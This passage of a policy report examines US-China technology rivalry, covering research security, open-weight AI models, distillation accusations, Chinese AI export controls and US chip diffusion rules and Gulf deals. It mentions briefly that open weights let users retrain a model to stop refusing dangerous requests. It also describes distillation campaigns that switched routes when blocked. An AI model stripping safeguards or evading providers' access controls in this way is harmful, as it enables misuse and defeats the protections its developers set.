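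Fear seems to have had more effect than the formal rules. Flynn and colleagues date the changes from about 2016, before the Initiative began, and found them even among ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China. VoxChina's *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* reports that scientists who judge proposals mark down collaboration with China even when the work is unclassified and outside export controls. *Pandora's Box* reports that the NIH's director later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers. Ending a programme may therefore not bring collaborators back.

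The number of researchers who left is less certain. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were volunteers, and Xie and colleagues caution that the survey probably exaggerates the Initiative's effect. Far fewer left. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning to China each year was four to five times its 2005–10 level. By 2021, it had risen to five or six times that level outside the life sciences. Most of that growth came before the Initiative and was probably due more to China's spending on research.

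#### Did China lose more?

Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if they had not lost American co-authors. Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline among researchers in China who had relied on American papers. The two results are consistent if people learn more from working with someone than from reading their papers, as both the Bucy task force and the Corson panel believed.

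*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, treats the fall in joint research since 2019 as a sign that protective policies are having an effect. The policies have certainly reduced collaboration, but whether they widened the American lead depends on how much each side lost. In 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers worked with Americans, and 99,000 Americans worked with Chinese researchers. If each of the Chinese researchers lost 6% of their citations and each of the Americans lost 10%, the total losses were about equal. This estimate is crude because the 10% comes from life scientists alone. Aghion and colleagues think China probably lost more, though they found that its output of top papers kept rising.

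None of these studies measures how many leaks the investigations prevented. In the catch-up example used earlier, a restriction that slows the leader's growth by 2% must cut spillovers by 3% to keep the gap the same size, or by 1% to keep the lead the same number of years. Restrictions on research could pass that test, but economists have estimated only the damage to science, and nobody has estimated the effect on spillovers.

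### Disclosure rules and the trouble with lists

In January 2021, days before leaving office, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which still governs research security. It requires scientists who seek federal money to disclose their foreign positions and funding, so that officials can look for conflicts of interest and of commitment, such as a second job that takes up time the grant has paid for. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research support must also run security programmes covering cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training.

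Disclosure is a milder tool than secrecy or exclusion, because a scientist can keep working with a foreign colleague as long as the funding agency knows. It also suits the offence the NIH inquiries mostly found, which was hidden money. But it works badly if scientists are afraid to fill in the forms. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 84% of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes in their paperwork.

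The National Academies committee had a broader objection to the way the government protects technology. Officials had traditionally drawn up lists of sensitive technologies, which made sense when military technology, such as spy satellites, had little in common with consumer products. Many civilian and military products now depend on shared "platforms", such as operating systems, 5G networks, genome editing and chip manufacturing, which companies in many countries help build. Restricting a platform therefore affects everything built on it, including products that American forces use, while restricting a single product achieves little if a rival can make something similar on the same platform.

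The committee wanted officials to ask first who was trying to use a technology against the United States and how, and only then to choose a response and check it for side effects. It also wanted funding agencies to decide before awarding a grant whether the work would be open or restricted. Any restriction would apply to that grant alone, so one sensitive project would not restrict research across a whole university. This is close to the rule in Reagan's 1985 directive, which the committee asked the president to reaffirm.

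The committee's central claim was that openness benefits an innovation leader because the leader can replace whatever leaks with something newer. This holds only while the leader innovates faster than its rivals, and the committee supported it with case studies and expert judgement, without estimating how much leaks. The chip controls introduced the same year are a partial counterexample. Chip manufacturing is a shared platform, but Washington found machines and memory chips within it that China could not quickly replace. The committee's argument is stronger for knowledge, which many countries can produce, than for equipment that only a few companies can make.

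### A science agreement with the rival

The United States has also tried engagement with China. In January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement. Washington wanted closer ties to counter the Soviet Union. The agreement obliges neither side to carry out any particular project, but about 30 protocols between government agencies and 40 further agreements were made under it.

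The clearest gains have been in health. In CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy credit US-China cooperation with a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects, and with flu monitoring that improved the seasonal vaccine. Neither country loses when the other has fewer birth defects, so competition is no reason to hold back such work.

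Critics doubt that China has reciprocated in scientific cooperation with the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China withheld flu strains needed for American vaccines, and notes that in 2019 China cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. Projects closer to commercial use caused more trouble. From 2009 a joint US-China clean energy centre brought together over 1,000 people from American universities, companies and national laboratories. Officials in both countries praised the centre, but some American firms complained that it gave away intellectual property and helped Chinese competitors in electric cars.

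The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it for five years that December. The new version covers only work between governments, while the old one also encouraged cooperation between universities. Each side promises not to detain or intimidate visiting researchers arbitrarily, and an annex calls for both to share data on equal terms. According to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, the agreement is limited to basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies.

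These limits address the complaint about electric cars, but they also exclude the technologies over which the two countries compete most. The remaining cooperation has little downside for the United States and lets its scientists see some of the work in Chinese laboratories. That access will become more valuable as Chinese science improves, if China allows it. China's last two five-year plans, unlike the 2016–20 plan, have no separate section on international scientific cooperation, though the Quincy Institute cautions that this does not mean China has lost interest.

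### Students and AI researchers

American policy towards Chinese students has been inconsistent. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" their visas, but in August of that year Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them. Students deciding where to do a five-year doctorate have to plan for the worse possibility. Flynn and colleagues had already found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, and that those who did come were 4% less likely to stay. Many went to other English-speaking countries, so China gained only some of the students the United States lost.

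In 2023 about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, while only 469 Americans were studying in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics see the Chinese students as a channel for leaks, although most of those who finish doctorates have stayed in the United States. The small number of Americans in China may be the bigger problem, because it means few are learning first-hand what Chinese laboratories can do.

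Funding rules have tightened as well. According to CSIS, new guidance in 2025 barred researchers with NIH grants from passing any of the money to foreign collaborators, whatever their country. The White House plan of August 2026 is much narrower. It would deny fundamental research funding to listed Chinese military companies, and the government also wants to trace indirect recipients. Because the companies could still read the published results, the ban would prevent few leaks, but it would also do little damage to American science.

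In AI, the United States depends heavily on people who began their studies in China. For its Global AI Talent Tracker, the American think tank MacroPolo traced where researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 had studied and worked. Of the top fifth of researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% worked in the United States and 11% in China, so by 2022 China was already keeping or winning back many more of its graduates. The 2022 figures are four years old, and the balance may have shifted further.

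Some well-known scientists have returned to China. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced his return in 2019 and later headed an AI institute at Peking University. The evidence for a wider exodus of professors is weaker. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) reports that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States had started since 2018, and treats this as a sign that tensions had damaged the older generation. But the group had been growing by about 10% a year, so about half would have joined within the past seven years even if nobody had left.

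According to MacroPolo, researchers with a first degree from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with a first degree from the United States. A fall in new arrivals would therefore hurt American AI more than the departure of a few professors.

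## Should the leader publish its AI models?

An AI company can publish a finished model in a day, whereas scientists who move abroad take their knowledge with them gradually. Most leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, while many Chinese companies release open-weight models. Americans disagree about whether to compete by releasing strong open-weight models too or to restrict such releases.

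### What a release gives away

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can use all of the model's abilities. They can also train it further, to teach it new skills or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps the training data, most of its training methods, its compute and the lessons of its failed experiments. A rival can therefore use the model without knowing how to build the next one. The Bucy task force thought in 1976 that selling a product passed on much less than teaching know-how, and an open-weight model is in this sense a product. But unlike a machine tool, a rival can copy it for free, and can also use it as the starting point for a better model. Many Chinese developers also publish detailed technical reports, which do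 pass on know-how.

When a company sells access through its servers, customers send questions over the internet and receive only the answers. Software usually does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

| | Open weights | Access through servers |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | The model itself | Its answers |
| Who supplies the compute | The user | The company |
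| Safeguards | The user can remove them | The company can monitor use and improve them |
| Sensitive data | Can stay with the user | Goes to the company |
| Can the company withdraw it? | No | Yes, at once |

The US government used this power of withdrawal in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards.

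If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would have come too late, because nobody can recall copies from thousands of computers. Licence terms offer only weak protection. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models forbade military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted one of the models for intelligence work. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do nothing more.

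The June order also showed foreign customers how suddenly they could lose an American service. A company that has downloaded a model, even a Chinese one, does not run that risk.

### Why a leader might publish

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* gives several reasons for publishing AI models. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on its maker, and businesses and governments can use one on data they cannot send to an outside company. Academics often need the weights to do rigorous experiments. Outside researchers can also find flaws and make improvements that the developer missed.

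Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the United States would lose influence by restricting its open models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to train a leading model, so they will adapt someone else's to their own languages and laws. If American models are restricted, these users will turn to Chinese ones, and China will influence technical standards and earn money from the products built on top. The restrictions may not slow China's progress at all.

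American companies have a commercial reason not to publish their models. A company that sells access to a model loses customers, and some of its research money, when it gives the same model away. A chipmaker such as Nvidia can still earn money from a free model, because anyone who runs it on Nvidia's chips has to buy or rent them. In congressional testimony published by the Brookings Institution, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) lists open models from Nvidia, Google and OpenAI but considers the American selection too weak. He suggests that the government might pay companies to develop more open models.

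Chinese companies have less to lose by publishing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says they are short of chips and struggle to serve customers while training new models. An open release lets users supply the compute themselves. It also attracts investors and staff, and undercuts American companies' prices. American chip controls have therefore probably given Chinese developers another reason to publish.

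### Who uses the open models?

Chinese open models have become more popular than American ones. On Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year, according to Just Security. Developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Meta's Llama was once the usual choice for such work, but Chan reported in April 2026 that Qwen had overtaken it. American companies use Qwen too, including Airbnb, which relies heavily on it for customer service.

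These figures are better evidence of developers' interest than of economic importance. A bank that downloads a model once and uses it for millions of customers adds less to the download count than an automated system that fetches the same model every night. American companies still earn far more from their models, because customers pay for access.

It is also unclear how much influence a popular open model brings. Airbnb can run Qwen without paying Alibaba or sending it any data, and could switch to another model later. But Chinese developers build some political censorship into their weights, so it can spread into other companies' products. Webster suggests that users may also think better of China or buy from its cloud companies, but nobody has measured how many do.

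The figures do support one part of the case for publishing. Many users want a free model they can control, and they have chosen Chinese models when those were better. An American model would have to be competitive to win them back, so publishing it would give away more.

### What would China gain?

A rival that downloads a leader's model gets the result of a training run without buying the chips for it. Controls on chips then no longer limit how good a model the rival can use, though they still limit how many copies it can run.

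The effect of publishing a model depends heavily on its age. If American companies published every model after a fixed delay, the best model available in China would never be behind by more than that delay. CAISI estimates that China is about eight months behind, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. Publishing year-old models would therefore give Chinese developers little that they cannot already match, but publishing new models immediately would remove the lag.

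The leader would give up more by publishing if its lead were longer. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario with slow Chinese chip production, the United States has 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030. That implies a Chinese lag of about fourteen months by the formula used earlier for chip controls. A rule of publishing models after twelve months would shorten that lag by about two months.

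Such a rule resembles the Bucy task force's advice on technologies that improve step by step. The main weakness of a fixed delay is that the gap in a dangerous skill can be larger than the average gap. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, thought a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos at cybersecurity. But Kimi K3, released the following month, fell well short of the strongest American models in government hacking tests. A year-old American model could therefore be unremarkable at most tasks but still be the best hacking tool available to download.

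Terrorists and criminals could also download a published model. Judging a release only by its effect on the American lead over China overlooks this danger. Developers would have to test each model for dangerous skills before publishing it, because they could not fix a mistake afterwards.

### How distillation works

Keeping a model closed does not stop others from distilling it, which means using its outputs as a teacher for a weaker model, the student. A language model writes by giving every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. In the original form of distillation, the student adjusts its probabilities *q* to match the teacher's probabilities *p*, by making this sum as small as possible:

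−Σ *p* log *q*

The sum covers all possible next tokens and is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to each token, not only which token is most likely. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute all these probabilities. But a closed model's customers usually see only the text, so the student has to learn from finished answers, which contain less information per question.

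Finished answers are still useful for training another model, particularly when they show the reasoning. If a weak model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, its developer must generate about a thousand attempts to get one correct solution to train it on. A stronger model that solves the same problem half of the time needs about two. Training the weak model on the stronger model's answers (distillation) therefore saves compute, which Chinese developers are short of.

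DeepSeek demonstrated the method openly in January 2025. It trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own model R1, and the smaller models acquired much of R1's ability to reason. Meta, an American company, had released its model's weights openly, so a Chinese company was building on what the leader had published.

### The accusations of 2026

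By April 2026 Anthropic had reported large distillation campaigns that it attributed to several Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns, and according to Chan the American companies had begun sharing information to stop them. In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on distillation.

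The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide customers' locations. When an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to its use in breach of the American companies' terms and recommended ways to detect and limit it.

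They also called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement", which goes further than the public evidence. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 15 billion tokens from American models would be about a thousandth as much. That is too little to replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge, but it could greatly improve the later stages, as DeepSeek's own demonstration suggests. Chan told Congress that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese companies have made real innovations of their own. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation, but that neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI.

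DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in *Nature* in September 2025. It wrote that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though some web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models. That is plausible, because such text is common online. But this explanation doesn't address the accusation that companies ran organised campaigns through hidden accounts.

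American defences against distillation may be having some effect. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November said the crackdown, along with the chip curbs, threatened the development of Chinese models. But stronger defences may require American companies to check their customers' identities or hide model reasoning that honest users find helpful.

Distillation narrows the difference between publishing a model and selling access to it. If a Chinese company trains a model on the outputs of a closed American one and then publishes the weights, some of the American model's ability becomes free to everyone. The American company then faces a free competitor without the influence that publishing its own model might have brought. The American company can rule this out only by not offering its model to the public.

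### Beijing considers closing

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI attended. Officials also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups and making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law. Two of Reuters' sources said the officials were worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

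Ten days later Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster notes that Xi also asked in that speech for AI to be secure and controllable. He thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness with security and control, although some listeners concluded that it had decided in favour of open models. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents will use open models, because the government already monitors the Chinese internet so closely. He thinks officials are more likely to intervene if an open model makes cyberattacks on China much easier.

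On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies had to begin registering some transfers that day, while the public had until 15 November to comment, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The strictest rules depend on a model's data and purpose. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays an explanation from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster:

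- China would ban exports of large models trained on its "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data".
- It would ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.
- It would also set thresholds for large models, at 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable.

Chinese companies that are short of chips may rarely reach the first threshold, but their best models could easily rank in the top ten. A model could therefore fall under the controls because it had nearly caught up with American ones.

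The Chinese proposal leaves a lot of room for openness. Foreigners could still use controlled models through websites, apps and APIs, which makes the proposal milder than the American order in June, which had also restricted access through servers. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports, presumably because nobody could take it back.

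Beijing justified the controls partly by the danger of AI that writes malicious software. A Chinese professor quoted by Global Times said the rules would also keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. Chinese companies have warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and lose them users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. American chip companies make much the same argument in Washington.

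The first decisions favoured openness. According to the same state-linked account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release open models and license them abroad by 22 October. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was available to download at about that time. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, concludes that Beijing is allowing the releases while making clear that it could stop them.

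### If the follower closes while the leader opens

If China did stop publishing its best models, American companies would have less competitive reason to publish theirs, because they would no longer have to match free Chinese releases. Publishing would also become an easier way to win users, since an American company could offer the best open model in the world without giving away its newest work. Users could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind.

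Jamison thinks the United States should respond to a more closed China by spreading American AI as widely as possible. He argues that a model with more users improves faster, because its developers receive more data and feedback. This argument mostly supports selling access to a model, since a company learns much less from people who run a downloaded copy on their own computers.

Knowledge would also flow mainly from the United States to China. Chinese developers could study American weights, but American developers would see less of the Chinese work on running models cheaply, an area where a shortage of chips has made Chinese companies inventive. In the catch-up model, the follower would still receive spillovers from the leader, and the leader's own growth might slow a little. The loss would probably be small while the United States was far ahead, and larger if China caught up. American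 officials would also find it harder to measure their lead if they could no longer download and test the best Chinese models.

Chinese companies may publish their AI models mainly because they are behind. A company with few customers and too few chips gains a lot by giving its model away, but it would have more to lose if it led the market. If so, Chinese companies could stop releasing their best models when those models become most competitive, and start-ups and laboratories that depend on them would need a replacement. If American companies had stopped developing open models by then, they might not have one ready.

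## Should the leader ration its technology among other countries or spread it?

Most countries will neither make the best AI chips nor train the best models, so they will get both from American or Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration decided to limit how many advanced chips most of these countries could buy. By July the Trump administration was encouraging American companies to sell them complete AI systems. Both administrations wanted to stay ahead of China. Biden's officials worried more that Chinese companies would end up using chips sold to other countries, while Trump's worried more that countries that couldn't get American technology would turn to China.

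### Three tiers and a cap

The Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and a few dozen other countries, including the Gulf states. The new framework required one for the whole world, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). It then sorted countries into three tiers:

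- Eighteen close partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying chips almost freely.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal.
- Every other country, from India and Brazil to Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), faced a cap.

Each middle-tier country was capped at a total of 790 million TPP, a measure of chip performance, through the end of 2027. That equals about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Data-centre operators could also apply to become "validated end users", which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes as part of the same package. An operator from a middle-tier country that met strict security standards could install the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. An operator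 from a top-tier country could build in middle-tier countries without counting towards their caps, but had to keep at least three quarters of its AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any other single country.

These rules did more than limit smuggling. The percentage limits would have kept most of the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, where a foreign government could not seize them or let Chinese companies use them. Operators that met the security standards could buy more chips, which gave them a reason to guard their chips well. The framework also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that a developer had already published.

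The framework's main weakness was diplomatic. Its middle tier contained most of the world's countries, including Israel and several NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal. CoCom had asked allies to help keep technology from the Soviet bloc, whereas this framework limited what some allies could buy themselves. A government in the middle tier had a reason to look for another supplier, even if it had no plans to buy 50,000 chips.

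The caps never took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the framework and promised a replacement. The Trump administration complained that the framework would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries. So nobody can say from experience whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or driven customers away.

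### Deals in the Gulf

Trump was touring the Gulf that same week. The administration began negotiating with one government at a time instead of applying a general rule, and it often combined chips with investment and defence.

The largest project is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 plans a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE inside a five-gigawatt campus. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts should start operating that year. G42's chief executive hopes to sell AI services from the campus to other countries, which would make the UAE a distributor of American compute as well as a customer.

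In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the UAE government, G42 and approved American companies there import AI chips without a licence. Officials cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the war that began in February, and its investments in the United States (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Neither reason has much to do with whether chips in Abu Dhabi are safe from diversion, though a government that depends on American military support has a strong motive to keep its promises.

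Qatar followed on 23 November. The Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, of which 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 for American companies' data centres there. The deal includes conditions on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks.

This is generous compared with the cap. If QAI bought only Nvidia's B300, which is about three and a half times as fast as an H100, it would own the equivalent of 350,000 H100s. That is seven times the basic cap for a whole country, though only slightly more than the Biden administration would have allowed a single operator with the best security status. The bigger difference is that Biden's officials capped total performance, while the Qatar deal limits the number of chips, so Qatar's allowance will grow as each new generation gets faster.

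### How much rationing came back

The Trump administration formally repealed the AI Diffusion Framework only in November 2026. The repealing rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also restricted renting chips to Chinese companies and brought back licence requirements for five countries that are neither rivals nor close allies, including Malaysia and Brazil. Officials described these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export control system.

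These licences apply to five countries instead of most of the world. American companies are exempt only if they file reports, and Chinese retailers and social media companies can keep renting chips to run their recommendation systems. The rule therefore targets leakage more precisely than the framework did. It is also less predictable, because officials will decide each application separately, with no published cap on how much a country may buy.

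A Malaysian data-centre company could buy Nvidia's chips without a licence in 2024. It learned in January 2025 that it would face a cap and in May that it would not, and since November 2026 it has needed a licence. An analysis in Lawfare attributes such swings partly to Trump's inconsistency and partly to the billions of dollars that export controls now cost the companies the United States relies on to stay ahead. The government tightens the controls for security, then loosens them when the losses become too painful. This instability gives customers outside China, too, a reason to look for another supplier.

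### A menu for foreign buyers

The general policy of spreading American AI rests on the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. The government asks groups of companies to assemble "full-stack" packages. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a package combines chips and servers with data systems, AI models, security software and cloud services. Another country's health ministry buying an AI system for its hospitals could then get everything from one group instead of negotiating with a dozen suppliers. Chinese companies often sell telecoms equipment and surveillance systems in similar packages.

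The Commerce Department launched its AI exports programme in October 2025 but did not accept full proposals until April 2026, after delays and what Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) called confusion. By the end of June it had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected. Officials said at a July meeting that they were short of staff for the work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

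On 16 November, the day the government released its rule on remote access, the department chose the first 33 groups. American commercial diplomats will now offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that a chosen group gets faster export control reviews, help from diplomats and priority referrals for federal loans. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

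Sixteen months after Trump's order, the programme had produced a list of approved sellers. The number of applications shows that American companies want federal help, but not that foreign governments want the packages. The Gulf deals are much larger, but they came from direct negotiations between governments, so they are not evidence that the programme works.

Even a long list of sales would not show that the programme works, because some would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil raised this objection in June in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), urging the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy and not to approve deals that companies would pursue without it. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If one of those governments buys more from Salesforce next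 year, officials could easily credit the programme with the sale.

Before the programme took applications, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed that the government welcome every country but spend its money on "swing markets", where American companies invest less than the country's strategic importance would justify (CNAS, 2025). By that standard, the Gulf is a poor place to spend public money. Its governments are rich and already eager for American chips. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region as having placed a huge bet on Nvidia. A poorer country choosing between a subsidised Chinese system and nothing would be a better test of such spending.

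### Leakage against switching

The case for rationing depends on how many exported chips end up serving Chinese companies. If 5% of Qatar's 300,000 chips did, and all were B300s, China would gain the equivalent of about 52,000 H100s. That is 8% of the compute that smugglers are thought to have brought into China through 2025. A leak of this size would help one Chinese developer a good deal but wouldn't change the overall balance. But Qatar is a small country with a large American military base, and similar leaks from every country in the middle tier would add up to far more.

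The case for spreading American technology depends on what foreign customers do when they cannot buy it. An opinion article, RealClearMarkets' *Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026), argues that the United States keeps its lead only if the world's chips, cloud services and software standards remain American, and that overly broad controls can have the opposite effect. In 2026, the danger that customers will switch to Chinese chips seems small. Huawei cannot make enough chips for customers in China, so a country refused American chips would struggle to buy many Chinese ones, and any it did buy would leave fewer for Chinese developers. The danger would grow if Chinese factories expanded quickly, as they do in one of Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030.

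Switching is much easier with models, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. Selling chips does little to prevent this, since a data centre in Doha full of Nvidia chips can run Alibaba's Qwen as easily as an American model. American model developers can therefore lose a customer who buys Nvidia's chips. Full-stack packages address this by selling chips and models together. The option for single deals is easier for smaller companies but gives up that advantage.

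The two fears also apply on different timescales. A diverted chip helps a Chinese developer within weeks, while a country's choice of software and suppliers may matter for decades. As with chip sales to China, the case for rationing therefore depends on whether the next few years will matter more than a longer commercial contest.

### Inventing or adopting?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has the best-known theory of why the longer contest matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the technologies that matter most to a country's power are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use. Such a technology adds little to national output when someone invents it, but a great deal over the following decades as factories, farms and offices reorganise their work around it. The country that gains most is therefore the one that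 spreads the technology through its economy fastest, even if another country invented it. The more common view is that a country pulls ahead by dominating a new industry while the industry is young and profits are high, which Ding thinks overlooks general-purpose technologies.

One of Ding's cases is the rivalry between the United States and Germany from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had better chemists, and its companies dominated the new synthetic dye industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which let American factories make interchangeable parts, first for products such as sewing machines and later for bicycles and cars. American universities were not yet the best in the world at science, but they and the technical schools trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who could install the machines, adapt them and agree on common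 standards. Ding concludes that a government should worry less about a few star scientists and more about how many people can put a technology to use.

The United States also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and millions of immigrants, and a handful of historical cases cannot show how much of its rise was due to machine tools. A more important objection for AI is that Ding's theory assumes adoption takes decades, which gives a country that was late to invent a technology time to catch up in using it. If a new technology gave its inventor a decisive military advantage within a year or two, or quickly helped it invent the next one, being first would matter much more than it did with machine tools.

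Ding's theory is also easy to misapply to exports, because it concerns how widely a country uses a technology at home, whereas the export programme spreads American technology abroad. If a hospital in Jakarta adopts American AI, Indonesian productivity rises. The United States gains revenue and perhaps influence, but not the broad growth that Ding describes. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each chip shipped to the Gulf also leaves one fewer for data centres in the United States, although American companies operating in the Gulf can still serve customers at home. Ding's argument therefore supports training American engineers and helping small American companies adopt AI more than it supports either the caps or the Gulf deals.

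### What a rival cannot copy

Military technology scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli offer a different reason to doubt broad restrictions. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that modern weapons have become so complex that a rival can rarely copy them, even with stolen plans. A modern fighter combines thousands of parts that must work together at extreme temperatures and speeds. Experienced teams hold much of the knowledge this requires and have never written it down. A rival also needs laboratories, suppliers and test equipment of similar quality.

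Gilli and Gilli contrast Germany's effort to match the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had comparable ships within a few years of the *Dreadnought*'s launch in 1906 because it already had the steelworks, shipyards and engineers. China had far more access to foreign designs, through espionage and trade, but its J-20 entered service about twelve years after the F-22, and they judged it inferior, particularly because of its engines.

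If they are right, a leader gains little by restricting students, publications and ordinary trade to protect such weapons, since the rival could not make good use of most of what leaked. Bucy's task force held a similar view of know-how in 1976.

But refusing to sell a finished product can hurt a rival more when the rival cannot copy it and has to buy it. The ban on the newest lithography machines is an example. Gilli and Gilli's argument about the difficulty of copying therefore favours a few strict controls on finished equipment over broad controls on knowledge. It hardly applies to the weights of an AI model, which a thief can copy perfectly and run on any suitable computer.

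### A race of production and scale

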